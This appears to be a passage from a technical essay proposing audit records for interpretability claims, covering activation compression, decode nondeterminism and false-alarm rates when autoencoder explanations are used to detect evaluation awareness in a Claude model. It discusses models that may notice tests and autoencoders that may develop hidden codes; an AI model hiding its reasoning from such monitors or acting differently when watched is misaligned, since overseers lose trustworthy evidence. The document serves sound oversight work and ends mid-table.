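*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites MIAME as a precedent for interpretability. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that nobody could compare them directly because their methods differed. The paper calls for community guidelines that set only minimal requirements, but does not propose a specific list.

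MIAME succeeded by the usual measures. Brazma (2009), in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*, reported that most scientific journals required it for publication, the major data repositories supported it, and other fields had copied it. According to *ArrayExpress update*, one repository automatically scores each submission against the guidelines.

Compliance was much weaker. For *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, two teams of analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two in principle and six partially or with discrepancies, and failed on the other ten. They failed mainly because data were missing, and most of the discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or the processing. *Evaluation of Gene Expression Classification Studies*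 looked at 48 studies in 2014 and found both raw and processed data in the two main public repositories for only eight.

The problem persists. In *How far are we from the era of big data in transcriptomics?* (2025), Escobedo-Muñoz, Carmona-Campos and colleagues examined about 45,000 microarray entries for bacteria in the largest public repository. About 17% had no raw data files, which the repository does not require. Submitters could also choose their own labels for many properties, and they used different names for even basic ones, such as the bacterial strain. The researchers judged that at least 44% of the entries could be reused in a large automated analysis.

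For interpretability, this suggests making the raw data field compulsory, fixing the vocabulary early, and having software reject incomplete records. There is also less reason to rely on goodwill than there was with MIAME, whose designers wrote it to guide cooperative scientists and did not try to close every loophole. A developer making a safety claim may have a commercial reason to leave a field blank.

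### A sample record

The following example record uses invented values and covers one transcript from the destructive-coding test. Together with similar records for the other transcripts and the comparison group, it would support the rewritten claim about Opus 4.6. The last column lists the kinds of claim that need each field.

| Field | Sample entry | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and record number | Claim 1, transcript 37 of 200 | All claims |
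| Model checkpoint | Internal snapshot name, hash of the weights | All claims |
| Input tokens | 6,212 token IDs, including system prompt and control tokens; tokenizer version | All claims |
| Source of the text | Destructive-coding test, version 2, task 14 | All claims |
| Population and draw | 200 of 3,000 transcripts, drawn at random | Rate, correlation, absence |
| Exclusions | Tool-call tokens; three crashed runs, replaced by new draws | Rate, correlation, absence |
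| Positions | 50 token positions and the rule for choosing them | All claims |
| Layer | Residual stream after layer 40 of 60, counting from 1 | All claims |
| Activations | File of 50 unscaled activations, no lossy compression, hash | All claims |
| Normalisation | Divide by length, multiply by 85 | All claims |
| Reader | Verbalizer version 1.3, hash | All claims |
| Reader's training | Starting checkpoint, layer, mix of training data | All claims |
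| Reader's prompt and decode settings | Full prompt, temperature 1, seed, length limit | All claims |
| Reader's output | Full text of 50 explanations | All claims |
| Grader | Model version, full prompt, date frozen | All claims that use grades |
| Grades | 2 of 50 explanations aware; no spoken awareness | All claims that use grades |
| Detection and error rates | Not measured | Rate, absence |
| Behaviour label | Model declined to delete the files | Correlation, cause |
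| Intervention and control | None | Cause |
| Software and hardware | Versions, number format, processor type, batch size | All claims |
| Times | Start and end of each step | All claims |
| Operator | Person who ran the capture; person who wrote the record | All claims |

A record with "none" in the intervention field cannot support a causal claim. For a steering experiment, that field would need to include the direction, its strength and the unit of strength, the layers and tokens where the developer added it, and the control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in their steering tests on Opus 4.6, used strengths of plus and minus 0.1, on a scale where 1.0 equals the average length of an activation at the model's middle layer, and added the vectors at every layer. Someone who applied "0.1" on another scale, or at a single layer, would not be repeating their experiment.

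The record of a patching experiment must include both texts and the measure of success. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of the second text can change the outcome. Measuring the change in the model's probabilities instead of its raw output scores can also change the outcome, and can reverse the ranking of the components that seem most important.

The sample record could not support a claim of absence either, because it covers a single layer and gives no detection rate.

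## Declaring lossy compression of activations

The sample record keeps its 50 activations whole, which takes little storage. If each activation has 8,192 two-byte numbers, 50 of them take about 0.8 MB per layer for each transcript, or about 330 MB per layer for the 400 transcripts behind the rewritten claim. Storage grows quickly if a developer keeps more. Activations for all 6,212 tokens of the sample transcript would take about 100 MB at one layer and 6 GB across 60 layers, or 2.4 TB across 60 layers for 400 transcripts of that length. Building readers takes far more storage. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its open Gemma 3 models.

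Developers keep a small selection of activations or compress them. Compression is lossy if nobody can recover the original numbers exactly, and the auditor needs to know whether the lost information could have changed the finding. Many models compute in two-byte numbers, so a file that stores activations as two-byte numbers is not necessarily compressed.

### Ways to shrink an activation

The simplest method is to store each number with fewer bits. The software finds the largest value in the activation, divides the range into equal steps and rounds every value to the nearest step. Four bits allow seven steps on each side of zero. If the largest value is 70, each step is 10, and every value between -5 and 5 becomes zero.

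Language models often have such outliers. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found that the largest value in a layer's input was 7 to 47 times the root-mean-square value. Rounding then deleted most of the small values, which damaged the models' ability to retrieve information from their context far more than random noise of the same size. An auditor who knows only the size of an error may therefore underestimate the harm.

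Rotating the activation before compression greatly reduces this problem. The software multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix that spreads each outlier over all the coordinates, and it can undo the rotation after decompression. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, full rotation brought the largest value down to 3.5 to 3.9 times the root-mean-square, and the error behaved much more like noise. They fed the rounded activations back into the running model, so they measured the model's performance and not a probe's. However, a probe that reads a coarsely rounded file is missing the same small values.

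Even the choice between two 16-bit formats can matter. Float16 has finer steps than bfloat16 but cannot hold a number above 65,504. When Khatri (2026) ran the open model Gemma-3-4B in float16 for *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, the activations exceeded that limit and 80% of the stored arrays contained no usable numbers.

Another method keeps only the largest values and their positions, and sets the rest to zero. Keeping the top 819 of 8,192 values shrinks the file about 5.5 times rather than tenfold, because each position takes another 13 bits. The method is risky if a probe's score depends on thousands of small values.

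Random projection multiplies the activation vector by a random matrix to get a shorter vector, perhaps 1,024 numbers long. The auditor applies the same matrix to the probe's coefficients and estimates the score from the dot product of the two shorter vectors. The typical error is about 1/√1,024, or 3%, of the product of the original vectors' norms. A developer who picks the matrix after seeing the data could try many and keep the one that gives the most favorable scores, so the auditor should choose the random seed.

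Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, combine rotation, rounding and projection. For an activation scaled to length 1, their rotation and rounding give these expected squared errors:

| Bits per value | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.009 |

Zandieh and colleagues also show that rounding designed to minimise this error biases products such as *w · h*, which is what a linear probe computes. With one bit per value, the product is on average about 36% too close to zero, so a score that should trigger an alarm could fall below the threshold. They remove the bias by using one bit per value for a random projection of the leftover error.

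A developer can also store the features that a sparse autoencoder finds active, with their strengths. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* cites a growing body of work suggesting that sparse combinations of features approximate many activations well. But the file loses anything the autoencoder's dictionary lacks, which could include what the auditor is looking for.

### Text as compressed activations

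A natural language autoencoder works as a lossy codec, a pair of programs that compress data and restore an approximation of it. The verbalizer does the compressing and the reconstructor the restoring, and training minimises the reconstruction loss

*L = E‖h − ĥ‖²*

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and *E* means the average over many activations and explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

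*FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²*

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. That guess has an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction has 1.

The autoencoders in their paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The one for Opus 4.6 scored lower throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models. The first stage of training, on written summaries, typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, a further day and a half of training on 16 processors raised it from 0.38 to 0.71.

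FVE is calculated from squared errors, so the error at an FVE of 0.7 is larger than it sounds. The unexplained share is 0.3, whose square root is about 0.55, so the root-mean-square error is about 55% of the activations' spread around their average. It is about 63% at an FVE of 0.6 and 45% at 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale activations to length 1, so an FVE of 0.7 means an average squared error of at most 0.3, not far below the 0.36 that Zandieh and colleagues get from rounding to one bit per value. For an activation of 8,192 numbers, one bit per value takes about 1 KB, while an explanation of 500 tokens takes roughly 2 KB. Text is therefore a poor way to save space, but it has the advantage that people can read it.

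FVE also ignores the original lengths that scaling discards. Zandieh and colleagues store them separately, at a cost of one number per activation.

An outsider cannot easily check the FVE of a developer's autoencoder. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the model's early layers, so a developer who withholds the weights will probably withhold the reconstructor too. The developer could instead supply a sample of original activations with their reconstructions, and the auditor could compute the FVE from those. The sample should come from the audited transcripts, because Anthropic trained its autoencoders mostly on text that resembles pretraining data, and the FVE may differ on other text, such as agentic coding sessions.

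### Testing the text for hidden information

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. The order of the bullet points or an odd choice of words might carry information to the reconstructor that no human reader would notice. In early experiments without the summary stage, the text in some runs became garbled even as the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by altering the explanations and measuring how far the FVE fell:

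| Change to the explanation | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the bullet points | Small drop |
| Paraphrase | Small drop |
| Translate into French | Small drop |
| Rewrite for coherence, removing contradictory claims | Substantial drop |
| Summarise in two or three sentences | Substantial drop |

Shuffling, paraphrasing and translating the text did not harm reconstruction more as training went on, which is good evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on the text's meaning and not on its exact wording or order. Coherence rewrites and summaries may have harmed reconstruction more late in training, but their results are harder to interpret because they also remove information that a human could have read.

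These tests would miss a semantic code, in which mentioning one topic stands for something unrelated. Explanations contain some false statements, so text can help the reconstructor without being literally true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would likely produce hidden codes. A developer who trains a new autoencoder, or trains an old one for longer, should therefore repeat the tests.

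### When a probe's verdict is safe

For a linear probe, an auditor can work out how much damage compression could have done. The probe's score is *w · h + b*. If the file contains *ĥ* instead of *h*, the score changes by *w · (ĥ − h)*. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

*|change in score| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ĥ − h‖ ≤ ‖w‖ · e*

where *‖w‖* is the probe's norm, meaning the length of its list of coefficients, and *e* is the largest error in any stored activation. The margin is the distance between the stored score and the alarm threshold. If the margin is larger than *‖w‖ · e*, the original activation would have given the same verdict.

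Suppose an activation has 8,192 values, a norm of 100, and a largest absolute value of 20. With 8 bits there are 127 steps on each side of zero, so each step is 20/127, or about 0.157. Rounding changes each value by at most half a step, or about 0.079, so the error of the whole activation has a norm of at most 0.079 × √8,192, or about 7.1. If the probe's norm is 0.05, the score can change by at most 0.05 × 7.1, or about 0.36.

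If the alarm threshold is 1.0, a stored score of 1.5 means the original score also crossed it, because the original was at least 1.14, but a stored score of 1.2 leaves this uncertain, because the original could have been anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56.

With 4 bits, the same calculation gives a maximum error of 129, which is more than the length of the activation and too large to be a useful bound. Rotation can also reduce the maximum error. If it brought the largest value down to 3.7 times the root-mean-square, the maximum error at 8 bits would fall from 7.1 to about 1.5, and the score could change by at most 0.07.

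For plain rounding, the auditor can compute the error limit from the step size, which the file has to include. Keeping only the largest values also limits the error, since no dropped value can be larger than the smallest one kept. Sparse features and text have no built-in limit, so the developer has to measure *e* by comparing every stored activation with its original.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the whole error points in the probe's direction. In the 8-bit example, an error in a random direction would typically move the score by only a few thousandths. But Sathyanarayanan and Xu's results give an auditor good reason not to assume that errors are random after coarse rounding without rotation.

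The bound also limits the error in a reported rate. Suppose a probe gives one score per transcript and flags 32 of 200 transcripts. If two of the flagged scores and three of the others are within 0.36 of the threshold, the original activations would have produced between 30 and 35 flags. The developer can therefore report a rate of 16%, with a range of 15% to 17.5% that accounts only for compression error.

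FVE is an average, so it cannot replace *e* in this calculation. Suppose a developer stores 990 of 1,000 activations perfectly and replaces the other ten with the average activation. The FVE would be about 0.99, yet those ten could be the only activations in which the model suspected a test. Similarly, if the direction a probe reads accounts for 1% of the variance, a codec could erase it from every activation and still have an FVE of 0.99. FVE does limit how common large errors are. At an FVE of 0.7, at most 30% of activations can have an error as large as the overall spread, but the auditor can't tell which ones.

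A sparse autoencoder's features begin as linear scores, so the same bound applies to those scores. Some autoencoders then set every score below a cutoff to zero, so a tiny error near the cutoff can switch a feature on or off. No comparably simple bound exists for a verbalizer, which is an entire language model. A developer who compresses activations before verbalizing them should run the verbalizer on the original and compressed versions and compare the grades of its explanations. The explanations vary even for an identical activation, so the comparison also needs repeated runs on the original.

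### Measured effects on probes and features

Khatri's experiments suggest that mild rounding rarely changes a probe's classifications. He trained 768 probes on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. He then changed the number format or the batch size. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 shifted activations by about 1%. When the probes used activations from the end of the prompt, where the text was identical in every run, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and 0.076% of individual classifications changed.

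The verdicts that changed were close to the threshold, as the bound predicts. They changed in both directions and partly cancelled out, so the change in accuracy was only about half the share of flipped verdicts. A developer should therefore compare verdicts case by case. Khatri also expects safety probes to be more sensitive than his, because they work on harder data with narrower margins.

Compressing the model itself can do more harm than compressing the record. Developers often round a model's weights before release to make it cheaper to run, while researchers may have studied the unrounded version. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied the same sparse autoencoder to the open model Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding its weights. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activation strengths in the two versions correlated above 0.9 over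 the same text.

| Bits per weight | Features that survived |
|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% |
| 7 | 81.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% |
| 5 | 27.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, the model's perplexity, the usual measure of how well it predicts text, improved even though almost a fifth of its features failed the test. Weak features failed most often. At 6 bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. An auditor could therefore lose a feature such as a faint sign of suspicion.

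These percentages depend on the cutoff. For Duan's other model, Pythia-70M, survival at 6 bits was 62% with a cutoff of 0.9 but 80% with a cutoff of 0.8. Both models are small, and Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, so commercial methods may do less damage.

An earlier study, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), had more reassuring results. It removed half the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Sparse autoencoders trained on the original models still worked on the reduced ones, though slightly less well than autoencoders trained on the reduced models. But the study scored each autoencoder as a whole, while Duan followed individual features, and some features can drift even when the autoencoder does well overall. If a finding depends on one feature, the developer needs to test that feature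 on the released model.

### How hospitals and the FBI declare compression

Medicine and forensics, where a lost detail can matter a great deal, have used lossy compression for decades. DICOM is the standard format for medical images such as X-rays, and a 2014 correction to it, *Clarify Lossy Image Compression Ratio*, sets out what an image file should declare.

Under DICOM, the medical imaging standard, software sets a flag once an image goes through lossy compression. The flag "shall not be reset", even if someone later decompresses the image, because decompression does not restore the lost detail. Separate fields record the compression method and the ratio, written as 30 for a ratio of 30:1. If the image has gone through several lossy steps, both fields list them in the same order. A compressed copy must be marked as derived and carry a new identifier. DICOM also recommends a note if the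 changes might affect a professional's interpretation.

The flag is optional in older image types so that existing files remain valid, but under the 2014 text, new types are expected to require it. There are no existing activation records to keep valid, so a standard for them could require the flag from the start.

DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2025) also requires a segmentation, which marks regions such as organs in an image, to carry the flag if any of its source images did. Probe scores and explanations computed from compressed activations should likewise carry a flag. Otherwise an auditor who receives only the scores would not know that the activations had been compressed.

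DICOM does not limit the loss. For one common compression method, DICOM's *Data Structures and Encoding* (2026) treats how much loss is clinically acceptable as outside the standard's scope. The compression ratio is also a poor measure of the error introduced. Rounding two-byte activations to 4 bits gives a ratio of about 4 whether or not they are rotated first, but rotation can greatly change the error.

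The FBI was stricter with fingerprints. In the early 1990s it worked with the US standards institute NIST to develop Wavelet Scalar Quantization (WSQ), a compression method for fingerprint images. According to *Compression Guidance for 1000 ppi Friction Ridge Imagery*, a study by the International Association for Identification, a professional body for forensic examiners, determined how much loss was acceptable.

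Vendors must prove that their software complies. NIST supplies 40 test images, which the vendor compresses at ratios of 5:1 and 15:1. The file sizes, settings and compressed values must match reference data within set tolerances, and the vendor's decompression software must pass 86 separate tests. The header of every compressed file identifies the encoder and the certified software. Certification covers a single combination of software version, hardware, operating system and compiler, and the vendor must recertify if any of them changes.

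The version number matters even when old software can still open the file. Version 3.1 of WSQ changed how software compresses some fingerprints but not how it decompresses them, and NIST slides on the change add "Version 3.1" to the declared name of the algorithm. Without that label, an examiner viewing a print could not tell which version of the compression rules had been applied to it.

One of NIST's fingerprint databases uses WSQ compression at an average ratio of 15:1. NIST also stored the first 13,500 pairs of prints losslessly in another database so that researchers can evaluate the compression.

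No one has yet run an equivalent of the examiners' fingerprint study on activations, so a standard cannot sensibly set one compression limit for all findings. Developers can still declare compression, as in DICOM, and test their compression software, as the FBI does. If the test activations came from an open model, an auditor could check the software without seeing confidential data.

### What to declare

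The declaration below extends the "Activations" field of the sample record. Its values are invented, and it assumes a probe that gives one score per transcript and activations that are rotated, then rounded to 8 bits.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Lossy compression | Yes; applies to all results computed from this file |
| Method and version | Random rotation, then rounding to 8 bits per value; software version; seed supplied by the auditor |
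| Ratio | 2, measured against the two-byte original |
| Error | Root-mean-square 0.8, worst case 1.5, for activations of length about 100 |
| Order of steps | Capture, rotate, round, store; the reader's own scaling comes after decompression |
| Original | Kept by the developer for five years |
| Effect on the result | No verdict changed in 200 transcripts; one score is within 0.07 of the threshold |
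| Compression of the model | None; same weights as the released version |

The order of steps determines what the error figure means. If the developer scales an activation from length 100 to length 1 before rounding it, an error of 0.015 in the file is an error of 1.5 in the original units. An auditor who missed this would underestimate *e* a hundredfold and accept verdicts that are not safe.

If the developer deletes the originals, nobody can check the measured errors or the count of changed verdicts, and a later auditor with a better reader can't apply it to the full data. For a record of 50 tokens per transcript, keeping the originals takes so little storage that a developer who deletes them should have to explain why.

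If the activations are kept only as text, the method entry should name the autoencoder and its version, and the error entry should give the worst reconstruction as well as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). The effect on the result is then the hardest entry to fill in. In the Opus 4.6 measurement, the finding comes from the explanations, so there is no uncompressed version of the result to compare them with. Running a linear probe for evaluation awareness on both the original activations and their reconstructions would at least show whether the reconstructions preserve that information.

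## Declaring decode and run settings

In the Opus 4.6 measurement, three language models generate text in sequence, first Opus 4.6, then the verbalizer, then the grader. A second run can produce different text from any of them, even if everyone is honest. To tell this ordinary variation from a false report, an auditor needs each model's decode settings, which govern how the software samples text, and its run settings, which describe the numerical environment (number format, software version, hardware and batching).

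### How the software picks each token

At every step, a language model computes one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Most modern serving software then picks a token by the Gumbel-Max method, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe in these steps:

1. Keep the *k* tokens with the highest logits and rule out the rest (top-k).
2. Of those, keep the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* (top-p).
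3. Use the seed to generate a random number *zᵢ* for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.
4. Multiply each random number by the temperature *T* and add it to the token's logit, which gives *ℓᵢ + T · zᵢ*.
5. Output the token with the highest total.

The Gumbel distribution makes the probability of picking token *i* exactly

*e^(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ/T)*

where the sum covers the tokens that survived the first two steps.

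Suppose the verbalizer's next word could be "evaluation", with a logit of 2.0, or "exercise", with a logit of 1.5, and the seed produces random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9 for them. The software multiplies each random number by the temperature, adds it to the logit, and picks the word with the higher total. At temperature 1 the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so it picks "exercise". At temperature 0.5 they are 2.05 and 1.95, so it picks "evaluation". Over many seeds, it would pick "evaluation" 62% of the time at temperature 1 and 73% at 0.5. At temperature 0 the random numbers have no effect, and the software always picks the word with the highest logit (greedy decoding). The choice between two such words could easily decide whether the grader counts an explanation as aware.

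The same seed always gives the same random numbers, so a developer who stores the seed can in principle repeat the draw. The record should also name the sampling software, because software that applies temperature before the top-p cut, rather than after it as in the steps above, can keep a different set of tokens.

Using the same seed does not guarantee the same text. Karvonen and colleagues generated text on one setup, then used another with the same seed to predict each token from the recorded text before it. Over 98% of the tokens matched. Even with that match rate, a rerun may not reproduce an explanation of about 500 tokens, because one different token can change everything after it. If each token independently had a 99.8% chance of matching, a rerun would reproduce the whole explanation only 37% of the time, and at 98% it would almost never do so.

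### Why the same settings can give different text

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example with 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the software adds 0.0016 to 1, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. In float32, a four-byte format, both orders give the same answer for these numbers, although other numbers still cause small differences.

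The order of addition depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the processor. When a batch contains many requests, a kernel can give each processor core a complete sum. Doing this with only a few requests would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and combines the parts at the end. Batch size therefore affects the rounding, and so does the hardware, since different processors use different kernels that group the additions differently.

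Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes varying output mainly to batch size, which a user can't predict because it depends on how many other people's requests the server processes at the same time. The paper shows that a common explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time.

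The lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Changing the hardware has a larger effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small open models with greedy decoding on three types of Nvidia GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, the answer text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems. This happens because near-ties are common. At about 1% of positions, the two highest logits were within 0.1 of each other, and switching GPUs typically changed the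 gap by about 0.06.

Small differences can lead to different conclusions. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics benchmark under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points in bfloat16, but the variation disappeared in float32.

These experiments compare text, but an interpretability finding depends on activations, which can change even when the text stays the same. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, measured changes of 1% to 5% in a model's activations after an upgrade from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software. An upgrade from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the GPU tested. For an activation of length 100, a 5% change is an error of 5, which could move the score of a probe with norm 0.05 by up to 0.25,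 not far below the 0.36 that 8-bit rounding could cause in the earlier compression example. If an auditor finds a difference of this size, the cause may be a software upgrade rather than tampering.

Cankaya also ranked the causes, roughly, with number format and the rounding of weights having the largest effect, followed by the software for the attention layers, then the GPU model, with batch size lower down. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports different outputs from two 16-bit formats on identical hardware. A record should therefore specify bfloat16 or float16, not just "16-bit".

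### What batch-invariant kernels can fix

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order however many requests it processes at once. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the lab's improved version and 26 seconds with the standard software.

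The guarantee holds only while the hardware and software stay the same. Cooper and colleagues used kernels that also fix the order across GPU types. Their version of the main matrix multiplications gave identical results on all three GPUs, but they left the attention kernels unchanged, and one problem on one benchmark still came out differently.

By late 2026, the two best-known open-source serving programs both supported batch invariance, but neither used it by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as still in beta. It works on recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the tested models include large ones such as DeepSeek-V3.1. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documents a similar mode, which also accepts a separate seed for each request. The seed defaults to 42, so repeated samples from the same prompt would be identical unless the user sets different seeds.

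Speed is the main reason to leave these modes off. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in tokens per second for Llama-3 models in SGLang's deterministic mode. The slowdown seems to be shrinking. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels in its V4 models. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that limits the extra work to the requests that need it.

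The slowdown from batch-invariant kernels hardly matters for a safety measurement. The 400 transcripts behind the rewritten claim need 20,000 explanations, or about 10 million tokens, and the developer has to generate them only once. Even at half speed, that is a small job for a company that serves a large model to the public. A developer that bases a claim on sampled explanations should therefore use these kernels if its software supports them.

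If the developer records activations from live traffic, slowing the whole service may be unrealistic. It can record the batch size instead. Cankaya found that standard software gave identical results on repeated runs if these conditions stayed fixed:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- the way the developer split the model across processors
- the versions of all software and custom kernels
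- the batch size at each pass through the model

The settings other than batch size rarely change while a model is in service, and recording the batch size adds one whole number per pass. If a server mixes new prompts with half-finished replies in one batch, the record also needs the length and status of each. No list of settings makes a few of the kernels for compressed weights repeatable, because their cores add results in whatever order they finish, so a developer should avoid these kernels when recording a finding. Cankaya tested only Nvidia GPUs, so a developer using other processors would have to check that the same list is enough.

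### Fixed tokens, sampled explanations

A developer can avoid most of these problems for the transcript by storing its token IDs. Anyone with the weights can then run the recorded sequence through the model in a single pass and collect the activations at every position. Temperature, top-p and seed have no effect because this pass involves no sampling, and each activation depends on the tokens up to that point but not on how the software chose them. The pass is also faster than regenerating the text because the model processes many tokens in parallel.

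Activations from a single pass over the full text can differ slightly from those computed during token-by-token generation, because the two methods add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. The record should specify whether the activations come from the original generation or from a later pass. A later pass is easier to repeat, since it does not depend on what else the server was doing when the model wrote the text.

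Cooper and colleagues found a good reason to store token IDs and not just the prompt. The chat template for one of their Llama models inserts the current date into the system prompt, so when an experiment ran past midnight, the model received different tokens for what looked like the same prompt. This made a false hardware difference appear in up to 38% of problems.

The transcript's decode settings still matter for a claim about a rate, because they help define the population. Someone could refute the rewritten claim about Opus 4.6 with a fresh draw of transcripts. But if the original transcripts were sampled at temperature 1 and the new ones at temperature 0.3, they come from different populations, and a different rate would not refute the claim.

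The verbalizer's output is random even when the tokens are stored. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample it at temperature 1, so a single activation has many possible explanations, and the record contains one of them. Suppose the verbalizer would mention a test in 20% of its explanations of some activation. A developer who samples once and gets such a mention reports it truthfully, but an auditor who samples once more has an 80% chance of not finding it.

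Greedy decoding would avoid this, but it would show only one of the verbalizer's possible explanations, and small rounding differences could still change the text. For evaluations in general, Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars, or float32 when relying on a single greedy run. Sampling several explanations also seems better for readers, because the share that mention a test is more informative than any one explanation.

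The record should contain the text of every draw. Otherwise a developer could draw ten explanations and keep only the most striking. If 1% of explanations falsely mention testing, ten draws will include at least one of these almost 10% of the time. The record should also give the seed for each draw, and the total number of draws so that an auditor can see if any are missing.

The rule for combining draws can matter more than any other setting. For the activation with a 20% chance of a mention, five draws would include at least one mention 67% of the time, but a majority of mentions only 6% of the time. A developer who chose between "any" and "majority" after seeing the results could report the same data as a warning or an all-clear. Draws can also be averaged. In one steering experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew five explanations of the same activation, edited each one, and averaged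 the changes into a single steering direction. They repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations, which showed how much the result varied.

### How 50 chances multiply false alarms

A transcript counts as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 explanations is flagged. The procedure can therefore catch awareness that appears only briefly, but checking 50 explanations also raises the chance of a false alarm.

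Let *q* be the probability that an explanation falsely mentions testing and the grader flags it. If the 50 explanations are independent, the probability that none is flagged is *(1 − q)⁵⁰*, so the share of transcripts with a false alarm is

*1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰*

At a *q* of 1%, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A reader that is right about 99 ordinary tokens in 100 would wrongly flag more than a third of all transcripts. The number of tokens matters as much as the error rate:

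| False alarms per explanation | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |

Two developers with the same reader could therefore report very different rates just because one sampled more tokens.

The hand check of the grader cannot rule out such errors. The grader and the researchers disagreed on 3% of explanations. If these were all false alarms, and ordinary explanations had the same error rate, the procedure would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts. Even if they had agreed on all 186 explanations, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.6%, which is still high enough to produce false alarms in 55% of ordinary transcripts.

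In practice, explanations from the same transcript are not independent. Nearby tokens share much of their context, and a conversation about software testing may produce misleading explanations throughout. False alarms then cluster in a few transcripts. Suppose *q* averages 1%, but all the false alarms occur in 5% of transcripts, where a fifth of the explanations are wrong. Nearly all of those transcripts will be flagged and none of the others, so the overall rate is about 5% instead of the 39% expected under independence. If all 50 explanations in a transcript are either right or wrong together, the rate falls to 1%.

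An auditor therefore can't calculate the false alarm rate for transcripts from the error rate for single explanations. Someone has to measure it on control transcripts, such as Anthropic's Claude Code sessions. Two of those 50 sessions were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations, so the errors look much more like they cluster by topic than like they are independent. Independent errors would suggest a rate of about 0.08% per explanation. With clustering, the two sessions could have contained anywhere from 2 to 100 flagged explanations, out of 2,500 across all 50 sessions, and the transcript rate would still have been 4%.

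Controls estimate the false alarm rate accurately only if their explanations cluster in the same way as those from the test transcripts. The two sets should therefore be similar in length. Fifty tokens from a 300-token reply lie close together and probably give similar explanations, while fifty from a 6,000-token reply are more nearly independent, so there are more separate chances for a false alarm. Controls much shorter than the test transcripts will tend to understate the false alarm rate. Subject matter also affects clustering, which is another reason to include risky but genuine coding sessions in the comparison group.

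If the developer stores all 50 grades for each transcript, the auditor can try other rules. Requiring two flagged explanations instead of one would cut the false alarm rate from 39% to 9% if *q* were 1% and the explanations were independent. The stricter rule helps much less if false alarms cluster, and it would make almost no difference in the example where they all occur in 5% of transcripts. If the gap between test and control transcripts remains under both rules, isolated false alarms are unlikely to explain it.

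### What to declare

The declaration below expands the sample record's fields for decode settings, software and hardware. Its values are invented.

| Setting | Transcript | Explanations | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
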